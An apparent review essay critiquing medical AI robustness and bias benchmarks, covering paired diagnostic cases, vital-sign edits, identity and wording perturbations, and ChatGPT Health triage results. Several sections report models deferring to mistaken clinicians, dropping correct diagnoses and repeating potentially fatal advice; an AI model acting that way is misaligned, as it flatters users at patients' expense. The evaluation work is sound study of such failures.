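*MamaBench* presents the gap between base accuracy and robust accuracy, which was 16 to 28 percentage points, as a sign that models are fragile. For GPT-5.4 the gap was about 20 points, but ordinary errors would account for more than 17 of them. Kimi K2.5's robust accuracy was 12 points lower than expected from its base accuracy, which is harder to explain by ordinary errors. The expected robust accuracies are probably somewhat low, because a model that knows little about a disease will tend to fail both versions of a case, so its errors fall in fewer pairs and it gets more pairs fully right.

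On MedEinst, the same calculation gives GPT-5 an expected robust accuracy of 29.5%, but its actual robust accuracy was 15.8%. The drop is much larger than ordinary errors would produce.

The paper's counts for one system show the problem. GPT-4o, with a program that looked up medical reference texts for it, got both versions right in 107 pairs, only the original in 60, only the altered case in 32, and neither in 18. It failed 60 of the 167 altered cases (35.9%) where it had got the original right, and 18 of the 50 (36.0%) where it had got the original wrong. The two rates are almost identical, so in this instance the bias trap rate is effectively the error rate on altered cases. GPT-4o may well have kept the original diagnosis in some of the 60, but the score can't show how many.

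GPT-4o correctly diagnosed 77% of the original cases and 64% of the altered ones, so the alterations made the cases harder, at least for this system. The marking may have contributed to the gap. Claude Opus 4.5 judged each answer against the reference diagnosis, with instructions to be lenient about names but strict about details that change the treatment, such as severity. If an edit made an illness more severe, a model could name the right disease but get no credit because it left out the severity. The paper acknowledges that the judge's blind spots may have affected the scores.

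The look-up program's ordinary search returned nearly the same reference passages for both versions of a case because the versions are so alike. The researchers therefore added a step that checks whether the passages cover each detail of the case and searches again for any they miss. With this system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 65.0% of pairs right, up from 60.8% on its own. The difference is nine pairs out of 217, which could easily be due to chance.

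### Newer models and misleading findings

More recent models are better at diagnosing single cases. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each made the correct diagnosis in 90.7% of 333 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 87.4%. A model that was 90.7% accurate on both versions of the paired cases would have a robust accuracy of at least 81.4%. But *KlinikeBench* doesn't use pairs, and a model might be less accurate on cases edited to resemble a different disease.

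The paired cases in MedEinst and *MamaBench* already include the deciding finding in their text. In a consultation, somebody has to ask about it or order the test that reveals it, and *KlinikeBench* also tests this. Claude Opus 5 covered 89.9% of the questions it had to ask, but completed only 44.1% of the required steps with tools. It met all the requirements of a task in 29.4% of attempts.

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, split 1,050 published case reports into short findings, about 26 per case, and showed them to a model one at a time. After each finding the model could either wait for the next or give its diagnosis, which ended the case. The nine models included recent open ones such as Qwen3.8-27B, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

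In 318 of the cases, the researchers added a finding that pointed to a particular wrong diagnosis. They wrote a strong and a weak version of each finding, matched in type and format, and inserted both at the same place. Comparing these versions is a better control than comparing a case with and without the finding, because any added text can change a model's response. When they added text with no new diagnostic information, a model's next response differed in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, depending only on whether the text repeated an earlier finding or was irrelevant.

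The strong findings lowered accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points more than the weak ones. A strong finding should affect a model's answer more than a weak one, but Feng's team and Chen's made opposite assumptions about whether it should change the diagnosis. In Chen's MedEinst, the altered finding is supposed to overturn the diagnosis, so a model that keeps its answer is wrong, while Feng and colleagues assume that the added finding leaves the diagnosis standing, so a model that changes its answer is wrong. They take the correct diagnosis from the published report, but the patient in that report never had the added finding. A model that gives a lot of weight to new evidence would tend to do well on MedEinst and badly on Feng's test, and neither score alone shows whether it gives the evidence the right weight.

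Feng and colleagues partly answer this. For each case, they marked the point at which the findings so far ruled out all nine alternative diagnoses. Models still shifted towards the wrong diagnosis when the misleading finding came after that point. If the earlier findings had excluded every alternative, no later finding should have mattered so much. But three language models set that point, and five graduate students with medical backgrounds and another model checked the cases, so the earlier findings may not have ruled out every alternative in some cases.

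The experiment also shows that the position of a finding matters. Shuffling the findings that came before the marked point changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases, though in some of these the model merely answered in one order and never answered in the other. With extra reasoning switched on, the seven models that offer it answered before the marked point in 94.1% to 99.7% of cases. Qwen3.8-27B was right in 72.9% of the cases it answered without the extra reasoning and in 36.8% of those it answered with it. If a tester reveals a case in stages, a model that answers early may fail a directional test because it answers before it receives the deciding finding.

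### Altered vital signs

A tester can change a heart rate by any amount, unlike a history of a blood clot, which is either present or absent. *DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) tested how eight language models respond to changes in vital signs. The researchers changed one value at a time in 1,001 notes on patients entering intensive care at a Boston hospital, for instance raising a heart rate from 89 to 120 beats per minute. They made 166,731 altered versions, including some that changed the patient's age, gender or ethnicity.

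The models predicted whether each patient would die in hospital and how long they would stay in intensive care, rather than making a diagnosis. The researchers therefore only had to say whether an edit made the patient sicker, without deciding which diagnosis the edited note supported. They graded each vital sign from very low to very high, and counted a response as correct if the predicted risk rose when the value moved away from normal and fell when it moved back.

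They used each note in two forms, the full text written by the hospital's staff and a short template with only the patient's age, gender, ethnicity and vital signs. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| | Full notes | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death moved in the expected direction | 67.1% | 87.9% |
| Prediction of death or survival changed | 4.4% | 21.9% |
| Length of stay moved in the expected direction | 65.2% | 81.0% |
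| Predicted category of stay changed | 3.4% | 29.0% |

A model whose output changed at random would move in the expected direction half the time. The weaker response to the full notes is not necessarily a fault, because one abnormal value deserves less weight when the note also describes the patient's illness, medication and examination.

About 7% of the patients died, so a program that always predicted survival would be right 93% of the time. On the templates, GPT-OSS-120B had exactly this accuracy, and its other scores suggest that it predicted survival for nearly everybody. Its prediction changed in only 1.6% of the altered versions. Its estimated risk of death moved in the expected direction in 82.4% of them, so the model did respond to the patients being sicker, but its estimates rarely crossed the threshold for predicting death instead of survival.

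Some of the responses graded as wrong are probably right. The grading treats high and low values as equally serious, but in intensive care a systolic blood pressure of 50 is far more dangerous than one of 150. A model that barely reacts to 150 may be responding appropriately. The researchers acknowledge this. They also drew values evenly from each range, and the range for a very low heart rate runs from 1 to 40, so some versions describe a patient whose heart beats a few times a minute while the rest of the note stays the same. A few hundred versions with values chosen by intensive care doctors might have been more informative than tens of thousands drawn this way.

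### Asking a model to write the change

Researchers can ask the model to edit a case instead of editing it themselves. A model that can identify why an answer is correct should also be able to identify what would make another one correct. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi tried this in *Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs* (September 2026), where only 228 of 900 model-written changes were valid.

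Six models each answered 150 questions from a medical licensing exam. For each question, the researchers picked a different option as the target and asked the model for the smallest realistic change to the case that would make the target correct. The model then rewrote the case and answered it again. An attempt was valid if the model's new answer was the target and the change was plausible and small.

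In one valid attempt, the task was to calculate the dose of heparin, an anti-clotting drug, for a patient who weighed 50 kg. The original answer was 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units, and the target answer was 3,000. MedGemma 27B changed the weight to 100 kg, which doubles the dose. In an invalid attempt, the patient was a man with signs of Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, and the task was to name the most specific finding under the microscope. GPT-4o mini changed the patient's sex to female but gave the same answer.

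| Model | Original questions right | Valid changes |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 63.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 24.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 18.0% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 10.0% |

MedGemma produced 95 of the 228 valid changes, and the other five models together produced 133 out of 750, or 17.7%. DeepSeek's model answered more than four in five questions correctly but rarely produced a valid change, so answering questions and producing valid changes seem to be partly separate abilities.

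The task was harder than it sounds because the target was the first listed option that differed from the model's own answer, however implausible it was for that patient. For some questions, there may be no small change that would make that option correct. *DiagLoop* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model is much better at constructing a case for a known condition than at diagnosing one. The low rates here don't refute that, because a model writing a new case for a given diagnosis can choose every detail, while these models had to reach an arbitrary answer with one small edit.

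The most common failure is also ambiguous. In 385 of the 672 invalid attempts, the model kept its original answer after its own edit. The edit may have been too weak, as with the Crohn's patient, in which case the model was right to keep its answer. Or the edit may have been strong enough and the model failed to follow it, which would be the error MedEinst tests for. Doctors could have distinguished the two cases by answering the edited questions, but none took part. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models under test, judged whether the change was plausible in 837 of the 900 attempts, and MedGemma judged the other 63. A valid result therefore means that a model changed its own answer to the target and that a model judged the change plausible, but nobody confirmed that the target had become the correct answer.

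The same study tested whether a description of the patient's race and sex would change the models' answers. The researchers put one of six descriptions, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with", in front of each question and compared the new answer with the original one. The two differed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). The rates for the individual models average 36%, probably because in those rates a question counts as changed if any of the six descriptions changed the answer.

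Neither figure is good evidence of bias. The study ran the medical models at a temperature of 0.7 and did not subtract the changes that occur between identical runs. The descriptions also often contradicted the case, because the program used 45 as the patient's age unless the question opened with an age in a format it could read. As a result, one question began with a 45-year-old white male and continued with a 25-year-old woman who had double vision, and the program could put a 45-year-old in front of a newborn's case. An answer might change because of such a contradiction. GPT-4o mini also flagged 3,128 explanations as containing stereotypes, but 1,932 of those flags fell into a category called "other", and no clinician checked them.

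## Changing details that should not affect the diagnosis

Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi tested the effect of race and sex, but contradictory descriptions, such as a 45-year-old in a newborn's case, weakened their test. Other researchers have run more careful invariance tests, changing who the patient is, how the patient writes, or what a colleague thinks of the case. In every such test, the researchers have to show that the change is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

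### Emergency patients with 32 identities

In April 2025, *Nature Medicine* published a test by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine in New York. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). Half of the cases were real and half synthetic, according to AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI*. The study measured decisions about care more than diagnoses, because the models had to decide how urgent the case was, which tests to order, how to treat the patient and whether to assess the patient's mental health.

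The largest differences concerned mental health. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* reports that models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times more often than clinically indicated. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* gives the same ratio but compares these patients with other groups, which doesn't require judging who should have had an assessment. Neither gives the absolute difference, so a ratio of 6.5 could mean a rise from 1% to 6.5% or from 14% to 91%.

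Income mattered too. Models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further testing more often for low-income ones.

An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), gives the size of the differences for each decision. It used 500 vignettes written by a language model. Each had a control version with no social description and 23 versions with one, such as "Black", "unhoused" or "high-income". The bias score is the average absolute difference between a group's mean answer and the control's, on a scale from 0 to 100%.

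| Decision | Least biased model | Most biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Further tests | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Treatment approach | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Mental health assessment | 2.2% | 25.0% |

Because the score ignores the direction of a difference, random variation always pushes it up. If a model changes its yes-or-no answer on 10% of cases when they are rerun, its mean answer over 500 cases would typically move by about 1.1 percentage points between two runs of the same version. Many of the scores in the first three rows are no larger than that, and the team did not control for variability in the models' responses. But three of the nine models scored above 20% for mental health, which chance can't explain.

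Pooling the models makes small effects easier to detect. Black, unhoused, Native American and transgender patients were 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more likely than the control to be rated urgent. For mental health assessments, the significant increases ranged from 2.5 to 32 points.

Two physicians reviewed cases in which at least five models began to recommend a mental health assessment once the vignette included a social description, and found no clinical reason for the assessment. In one case, a 45-year-old had hurt their back lifting a heavy box. Models recommended the assessment when the patient was described as gay, bisexual or transgender, but also when the patient was described as heterosexual. The same happened in four of the five cases that the paper prints. Doctors rarely record sexual orientation in a note about back pain, so mentioning it may make a model more likely to treat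 it as relevant. A patient described as heterosexual is therefore a better comparison for a gay patient than one with no stated orientation. Omar's team report that a difference of about 32% remained in that comparison.

The direction of an effect can also depend on the complaint. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, tested 100 synthetic cases of dizziness, each in a neutral form and with 33 social descriptions. Models were 7.7 percentage points less likely to refer homeless patients for mental health care, whereas in the earlier study they were more likely to do so.

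### When identity is evidence

A patient's identity is evidence if it makes one diagnosis more likely than another, given everything else in the record. In that case, a different diagnosis may be correct when the identity is changed.

| Detail | Example in which it is evidence |
|---|---|
| Age | Chest pain during exercise is much more likely to come from narrowed heart arteries at 70 than at 20 |
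| Sex | Lower abdominal pain can come from an ectopic pregnancy only in a patient who can become pregnant |
| Ancestry | Sickle cell disease, which causes attacks of severe pain, is more common in people with West African ancestry |
| Housing | Tuberculosis spreads easily in crowded shelters |

Race is only a rough guide to ancestry, so a system that has the patient's test result for sickle cell disease should give race almost no weight.

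Housing can also change the right care without changing the diagnosis. A hospital that would send a housed patient with an infected wound home may admit a homeless one, because wounds are hard to keep clean on the street. Some of the extra admissions that the nine models recommended for homeless patients may therefore have been reasonable. It is much harder to think of a medical reason to give a CT scan to a rich patient but not to a poor one with the same symptoms.

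The mental health results are harder to judge, because the groups do differ in how often they have these conditions. HealthDay's *LGBTQ+ Stress and Stigma Increase Risk of Mental Health Problems* reports that the odds of depression were 2.6 times as high for gender diverse people assigned female at birth as for cisgender heterosexual men. If 10% of otherwise similar cisgender heterosexual men had depression, about 22% of the gender diverse group would have it. Mental Health UK's *LGBTQIA+ people’s mental health* says that LGBTQIA+ people are one and a half times as likely as others to develop depression and anxiety.

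That is much smaller than a sixfold difference, but a ratio of recommendations is not comparable with a ratio of risks. Suppose a model recommends an assessment whenever it puts the risk above 15%. Raising its estimate from 10% to 22% would change its recommendation for every such patient, so a moderate difference in risk can produce a very large difference in recommendations. The physicians' finding that nothing in the cases called for an assessment is therefore better evidence of bias than the ratio of six or seven.

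Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing cases in which identity should hardly matter. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese language models, used 19 cases of complaints such as headache, cough and chest pain because the researchers judged that these had little or no link to the patient's social characteristics. That is doubtful for chest pain, where the patient's sex may matter. The design is otherwise strong. The study tested every combination of two values each for sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, 32 versions in all, and ran each version 25 times. This let the researchers separate the effect of income from that of education, and both from random variation.

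A more direct method is to have doctors decide on the right answer for each version separately, without knowing that other versions exist. If they also order more tests for the older patient, the model is right to do so, but if they don't order more for the richer one, the model's extra tests have no such justification. This method requires many doctors because each should see only one version of a case.

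Tessler and colleagues found that differences between groups shrank when a case contained clearer clinical information. This is reassuring for patients with clear symptoms, but it doesn't show whether the differences were legitimate, because decisive findings leave less room both for prejudice and for proper use of age or sex.

### Typing errors, tone and formatting

How a patient writes is rarely evidence of disease, so when a test changes only the wording, it is easier to justify expecting the same diagnosis. These tests matter most for products that read patients' own messages, such as ChatGPT Health, which launched in January 2026, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

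Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, rewrote patients' messages in nine ways. They began with 100 synthetic messages from cancer patients and 175 health questions from Reddit. Removing those about conditions tied to one sex, such as ovarian or prostate cancer, left 61 messages and 147 questions. Simple programs added typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or changed all the letters to upper or lower case. A small language model, Llama-3-8B, swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the tone more uncertain or more colourful.

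Each of four models then answered every message three times, and the researchers recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage the problem at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or other medical resource. The table covers only the advice about managing at home. The researchers subtracted the disagreement between repeated runs of the original message, so the table shows changes beyond ordinary randomness.

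| Edit | Advice changed, in percentage points | Changed towards less care |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| All upper case | 5.4 | 3.6 |

In these figures, the direction of the change depends on the edit, though Gourabathina's team emphasise that the edits reduced care. Nearly all the extra changes after a switch to lower case went towards less care. After typing errors, only about one in seven did, so most of the others must have gone towards more care. The researchers say they aim to show that answers change, not that a particular edit will reliably push them one way.

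Some changes were clearly harmful. Among patients who doctors had judged should not manage alone, colourful language made models wrongly switch to recommending self-management 5.9 percentage points more often. The team also report about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients after the program inserted extra spaces.

Colourful language had the largest effect, but it is also the edit most likely to be relevant to the diagnosis. A patient who describes a pain in dramatic words may be reporting a worse pain, and the rewritten messages were about a tenth longer than the originals. When Yang and colleagues compared similar edits with ordinary paraphrases, only colourful language still had an effect. The program that inserted spaces can't have changed the meaning of any message, so its 6.4-point effect is better evidence of a fault, even though it is half as large.

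Llama-3-8B was one of the four models tested. It also wrote four of the nine edits and extracted the recommendations from every model's answers. The team checked samples of its output by hand. The other three models were GPT-4, the larger Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, all of which are now well behind the best models.

The team also had the models diagnose 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exams, with seven of the edits applied. The models diagnosed some of these cases through a simulated conversation. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 percentage points for every edit and every format. It is odd that lower case letters, typing errors and a change of gender should all lower accuracy by about the same amount. Models may be fragile, or something else may have differed between the original and edited runs. Rerunning the original cases under the same conditions as the edited ones would help to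 distinguish these explanations.

### A stress test with messy stories

Patients also wander off the subject, contradict their test results and tell events out of order. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, wrote 240 cases, each in a plain and a messy version. The messy versions covered six kinds of change, with 40 cases for each: irrelevant detail, everyday language, contradictions, strong emotion, scrambled chronology, and a changed identity. In one messy version, a patient worries at length about hair loss and a scraped knee, and mentions sudden chest pain in passing.

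The researchers tested seven models. Two of their measures matter here. One is a flip rate that counts only correct answers that become wrong. The other scores how much relevant information a model extracts from a case:

index = recall × purity / log₁₀(number of tokens + 1)

Recall is the share of the important facts that the model reported, and purity is the share of its reported facts that were on the answer key. Tokens are the pieces of words in its answer, and longer answers score lower.

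A version of Qwen3-32B compressed to four bits per number, so that it can run on cheaper hardware, had some of the lowest flip rates. When everyday language replaced medical terms, it flipped in 2.6% of cases, against 5.1% for GPT-5. But it scored only 1.06 on the information index for stories full of irrelevant detail, while GPT-5 scored 4.98. Shen and colleagues conclude that the model seemed stable because it used too little of the information in any case for the changes to affect it. They compare this to advanced cirrhosis, in which blood tests for liver damage can return to normal because so few liver cells remain to be damaged.

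This can happen, as with the program that answers "pneumonia" to every case, but the study's counts fit the explanation poorly. The table shows the 40 cases that contain contradictions, such as a patient denying drinking despite laboratory signs of alcohol damage.

| Model | Right on plain version | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Right on messy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 | 9 | 5 | 29 |
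| DeepSeek | 34 | 2 | 6 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39 | 4 | 0 | 35 |
| Qwen3-Max | 40 | 6 | 0 | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B, compressed | 38 | 2 | 1 | 37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33 | 9 | 2 | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B with medical training | 28 | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The compressed model was right on 37 of the 40 messy cases, more than any other model except DeepSeek. A model that picked up almost none of the details could do that only if the questions could be answered without them. The compressed model also reported 93% of the important facts from plain versions of other cases. The low index scores come from different cases and a different task, so they can't show why this model's judgements stayed the same.

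The paper reports average index scores of up to 6.1, which its published formula can't produce. Recall and purity can't exceed 1, so a 99-token answer can score at most 0.5, and even a one-token answer can't score above 3.4. The reported numbers must come from some other calculation, so it is hard to say how much information the compressed model missed. The study also can't show that compression was the cause, because it compares the compressed model with Qwen3-Max, a different model, instead of with the uncompressed Qwen3-32B.

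GPT-5 switched to a wrong answer in 9 of the 33 contradiction cases it had first got right (27%), and DeepSeek did so in 2 of 34 (6%). With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 15% to 44% for GPT-5 and about 2% to 19% for DeepSeek. GPT-5 also corrected five earlier mistakes, so its number of correct answers fell only from 33 to 29. The difference between nine new errors and five corrections could easily be due to chance.

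Shen's team suggest that GPT-5 gave in to patients because its training rewarded agreeable answers. This is speculation, since they didn't compare versions of GPT-5 with and without that training. The explanation would also have to account for why other chatbots, whose makers use similar methods, flipped less. The printed example of a contradiction case points to another possible cause. Its plain version already contains the contradiction, and labels the patient's blurred vision and itching as suspected complications of diabetes. The messy version drops those labels. If other pairs are similar, some flips may be due to the loss of this hint.

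The printed identity pair has a similar fault. It changes a 45-year-old male engineer with crushing chest pain into a 68-year-old female cleaner whose chest feels "a bit tight" and who would rather talk about her itchy feet. Because the reported symptoms change along with the patient's identity, a difference in the answers is weak evidence of bias.

The last two rows of the contradiction table are a fairer comparison, because the models differ only in the extra training on medical texts. The model with that training changed its answer in half of the cases it had first got right, compared with 27% for the model without it. This is a good reason to retest a model after medical training, though the result comes from one small model and one way of training it.

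### When a clinician offers an opinion

A doctor who consults an AI system may tell it what she already suspects. Unlike a typing error, her opinion can be relevant to the diagnosis. If she is usually right, a good system should give her view some weight, but it should still notice when she is wrong.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 61 published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers ran eight models in 21 settings, which differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. In each setting, they ran each case 20 times in three forms: alone, with an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and with a mistaken clinician's list. To make the mistaken list, they deleted the correct diagnosis and replaced the expert's next steps with ones an inexperienced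 doctor might propose. The prompt told the models to do their own analysis and not to copy the clinician.

With the expert's list, models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and every setting improved. With the mistaken list, they included it 5.4 points less often. The loss was statistically significant in 14 settings and largest for GPT-4o, at 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. Part of the gain probably came from copying, as Lopez and colleagues acknowledge, since the expert's list contained the correct diagnosis. The loss is harder to discount, because the mistaken list omitted the correct diagnosis but gave no evidence against it.

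Models also repeated dangerous advice. Clinicians rated how much harm each mistaken next step could do. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the steps that could lead to a patient's death in at least one of its 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting repeated 11%. Keeping only steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average share of these steps repeated across all settings from 32.1% to 5.3%. The same filter kept 73.1% of the expert's helpful steps.

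In another experiment, a simulated clinician argued for the right diagnosis when the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when the model was right.

| Model | Wrong model accepts the right diagnosis | Right model accepts a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-80B, standard | 93.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
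| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% |
| Qwen3-80B, reasoning version | 11.9% | 6.6% |

When GPT-5 with reasoning was wrong, it rejected nearly three quarters of the correct arguments (middle column), yet it would rank among the safest models here on the last column alone. GPT-5 without reasoning gave in to bad arguments much more often, but it was better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The difference between its two columns was about 41 points, compared with about 20 for GPT-5 with reasoning.

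The clinician's reasons had opposite effects on the two models. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis in 45.7% of runs when the clinician supported the wrong argument with reasons, and in 16.5% when the clinician only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 42.9% of runs with reasons and 73.9% without them. A test that uses only one style of argument could therefore rank the models wrongly.

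GPT-4o's tendency to agree also casts doubt on an experiment in the 2024 study of patient identity. Omar's team took 40 cases in which GPT-4o had recommended a mental health assessment only after they added a social description, and challenged the recommendation as possibly biased. GPT-4o withdrew it in 24 cases. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary of the study's published version, says of a similar result that prompting reduced bias in 67% of cases. But a model that drops a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when a doctor disagrees might withdraw almost any recommendation when challenged. Challenging justified recommendations as well would have shown whether GPT-4o withdrew biased ones more often.

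### Telling a model to ignore irrelevant details

In *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis*, Subedi (2025) added irrelevant details to 52 invented cases. ChatGPT-4o changed 30% of its diagnoses and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed 40%, though both always gave the same diagnosis when he repeated an unaltered case. An obvious remedy is to warn the model about irrelevant details before it answers.

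In *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025) tested an instruction telling models to imagine that the irrelevant facts were different and to answer with those facts removed. They used two epilepsy cases, one about diagnosis and one about treatment. In the diagnostic case, the patient has had three episodes of collapse and shaking, and brain tests are normal. One version describes a male banker from Texas, the other an undocumented woman from Mexico in dirty clothes. Six models answered every version ten times with the instruction and ten times without.

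The table gives the share of answers that named epilepsy, with the banker first and the woman second.

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80%, 50% | 100%, 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100%, 30% | 100%, 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 40%, 0% | 80%, 30% |
| Grok 4.1 | 60%, 0% | 10%, 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0%, 0% | 20%, 0% |

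Averaged over the models, the gap between the two patients fell from 45 to 27 percentage points, and accuracy rose from 36% to 55%. In the treatment case, the gap fell from 25 to 8 points and accuracy rose from 51% to 63%.

The results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. The instruction clearly worked for Gemini 3 Pro, whose correct answers for the woman went from none in ten to ten in ten. Grok's gap nearly closed because it stopped diagnosing epilepsy in the banker. Claude Opus 4.5 had no gap at first because it was wrong about both patients every time, and a gap appeared when it got the banker right twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from three correct answers to none, which could be chance.

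All 480 answers come from two cases, so the study can't show how the instruction would work for other diseases. It also changed sex, origin, occupation and hygiene together, and not all of these are irrelevant. Seizure-like attacks with a psychological cause are more common in women, so a model had some reason to consider them more seriously for the second patient, though hardly enough to explain a drop from 70% to zero. Since accuracy also rose for the banker, part of the benefit may come from telling a model to think again. An equally long instruction that didn't mention irrelevant facts would have been a useful control.

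Bhansali and colleagues did not test a case in which the social detail mattered, so we don't know how many errors the instruction would cause in such cases. The instruction leaves the model to determine which details are irrelevant, and a model that has learned to ignore housing might ignore it in a patient with a chronic cough who sleeps in a shelter where others have tuberculosis. Suppose housing is irrelevant in 90 of 100 cases and decides the diagnosis in the other 10. Without the instruction, a model makes 9 errors in the first group and 1 in the second. With the instruction, it makes 4 in the first and 7 in the second. An invariance test on the 90 cases would show errors falling by more than half, even though total errors rose from 10 to 11. Directional tests on the same detail would reveal the new errors.

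Lopez's team tested prompts against misleading opinions using both mistaken lists and expert lists. One prompt told the model that the clinician was inexperienced, another had the clinician admit to being unsure, and a third did both. Without these prompts, the mistaken list reduced how often GPT-5 without reasoning included the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. Each prompt closed that gap, and GPT-5 still gained as much as before from an expert's list. Results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were broadly similar. The prompts were less effective against the most dangerous advice. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one run without the prompts, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with them.

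## The ChatGPT Health triage test and the dispute over it

Bhansali and colleagues changed several details about a patient at once, so they couldn't tell which of them had affected the diagnosis. A factorial test avoids this problem by varying several details in every combination. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used this method on ChatGPT Health two days after its launch. It reported that ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. Other researchers soon disputed how much of that figure was due to the test itself.

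### Sixteen versions of every case

The team varied four details, each with two values. The patient was Black or white, and a man or a woman. A remark from somebody else, such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", was either included or left out, and so was an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of transport. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of each case. Eight describe a Black patient and eight a white one, and the other three details vary in the same way within each group, so comparing the two groups isolates the effect of race. Regrouping the same 16 answers by another detail gives the effect of that detail.

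The 30 scenarios covered 21 areas of medicine. Clinicians wrote each one twice, once with only symptoms and history and once with measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. Each of the resulting 60 vignettes had 16 versions, for a total of 960 prompts. The team entered each prompt once, in a new conversation.

Three physicians decided how urgently each patient needed care. They accepted only one urgency level for 30 of the vignettes and two neighbouring levels for the other 30. The table shows the results for the 30 vignettes with one accepted level.

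| Correct level | Vignettes | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

### Two illnesses behind the 52%

The 64 answers about emergencies come from four vignettes, which describe only two patients, one with an asthma attack and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. After the reviewers asked about the small number of emergencies, the team also tested four classic ones. The supplement to Ramaswamy and colleagues' article gives the counts.

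| Emergency | Answers that were not urgent enough |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 128 |

Asthma cases account for 28 of the 33 failures. The chatbot told patients with ketoacidosis to go to the hospital in 27 of 32 answers, although Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that it didn't.

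If the 64 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would be about 40% to 63%. But the 16 versions of each vignette are nearly the same case, and the rate depends mostly on which illnesses the team chose. It was 88% for asthma and 16% for ketoacidosis. Adding the four classic emergencies lowers the overall rate to 17% (33 of 192). That isn't an estimate for emergencies in general either, because the team also picked those four by hand. The team tested those four more than two weeks after the others, when OpenAI may already have changed the model.

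One reviewer made much the same point in the published peer review file, writing that if the variations hardly affect the output, the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". The reviewer also thought ChatGPT Health seemed to handle emergencies better than the paper had first suggested.

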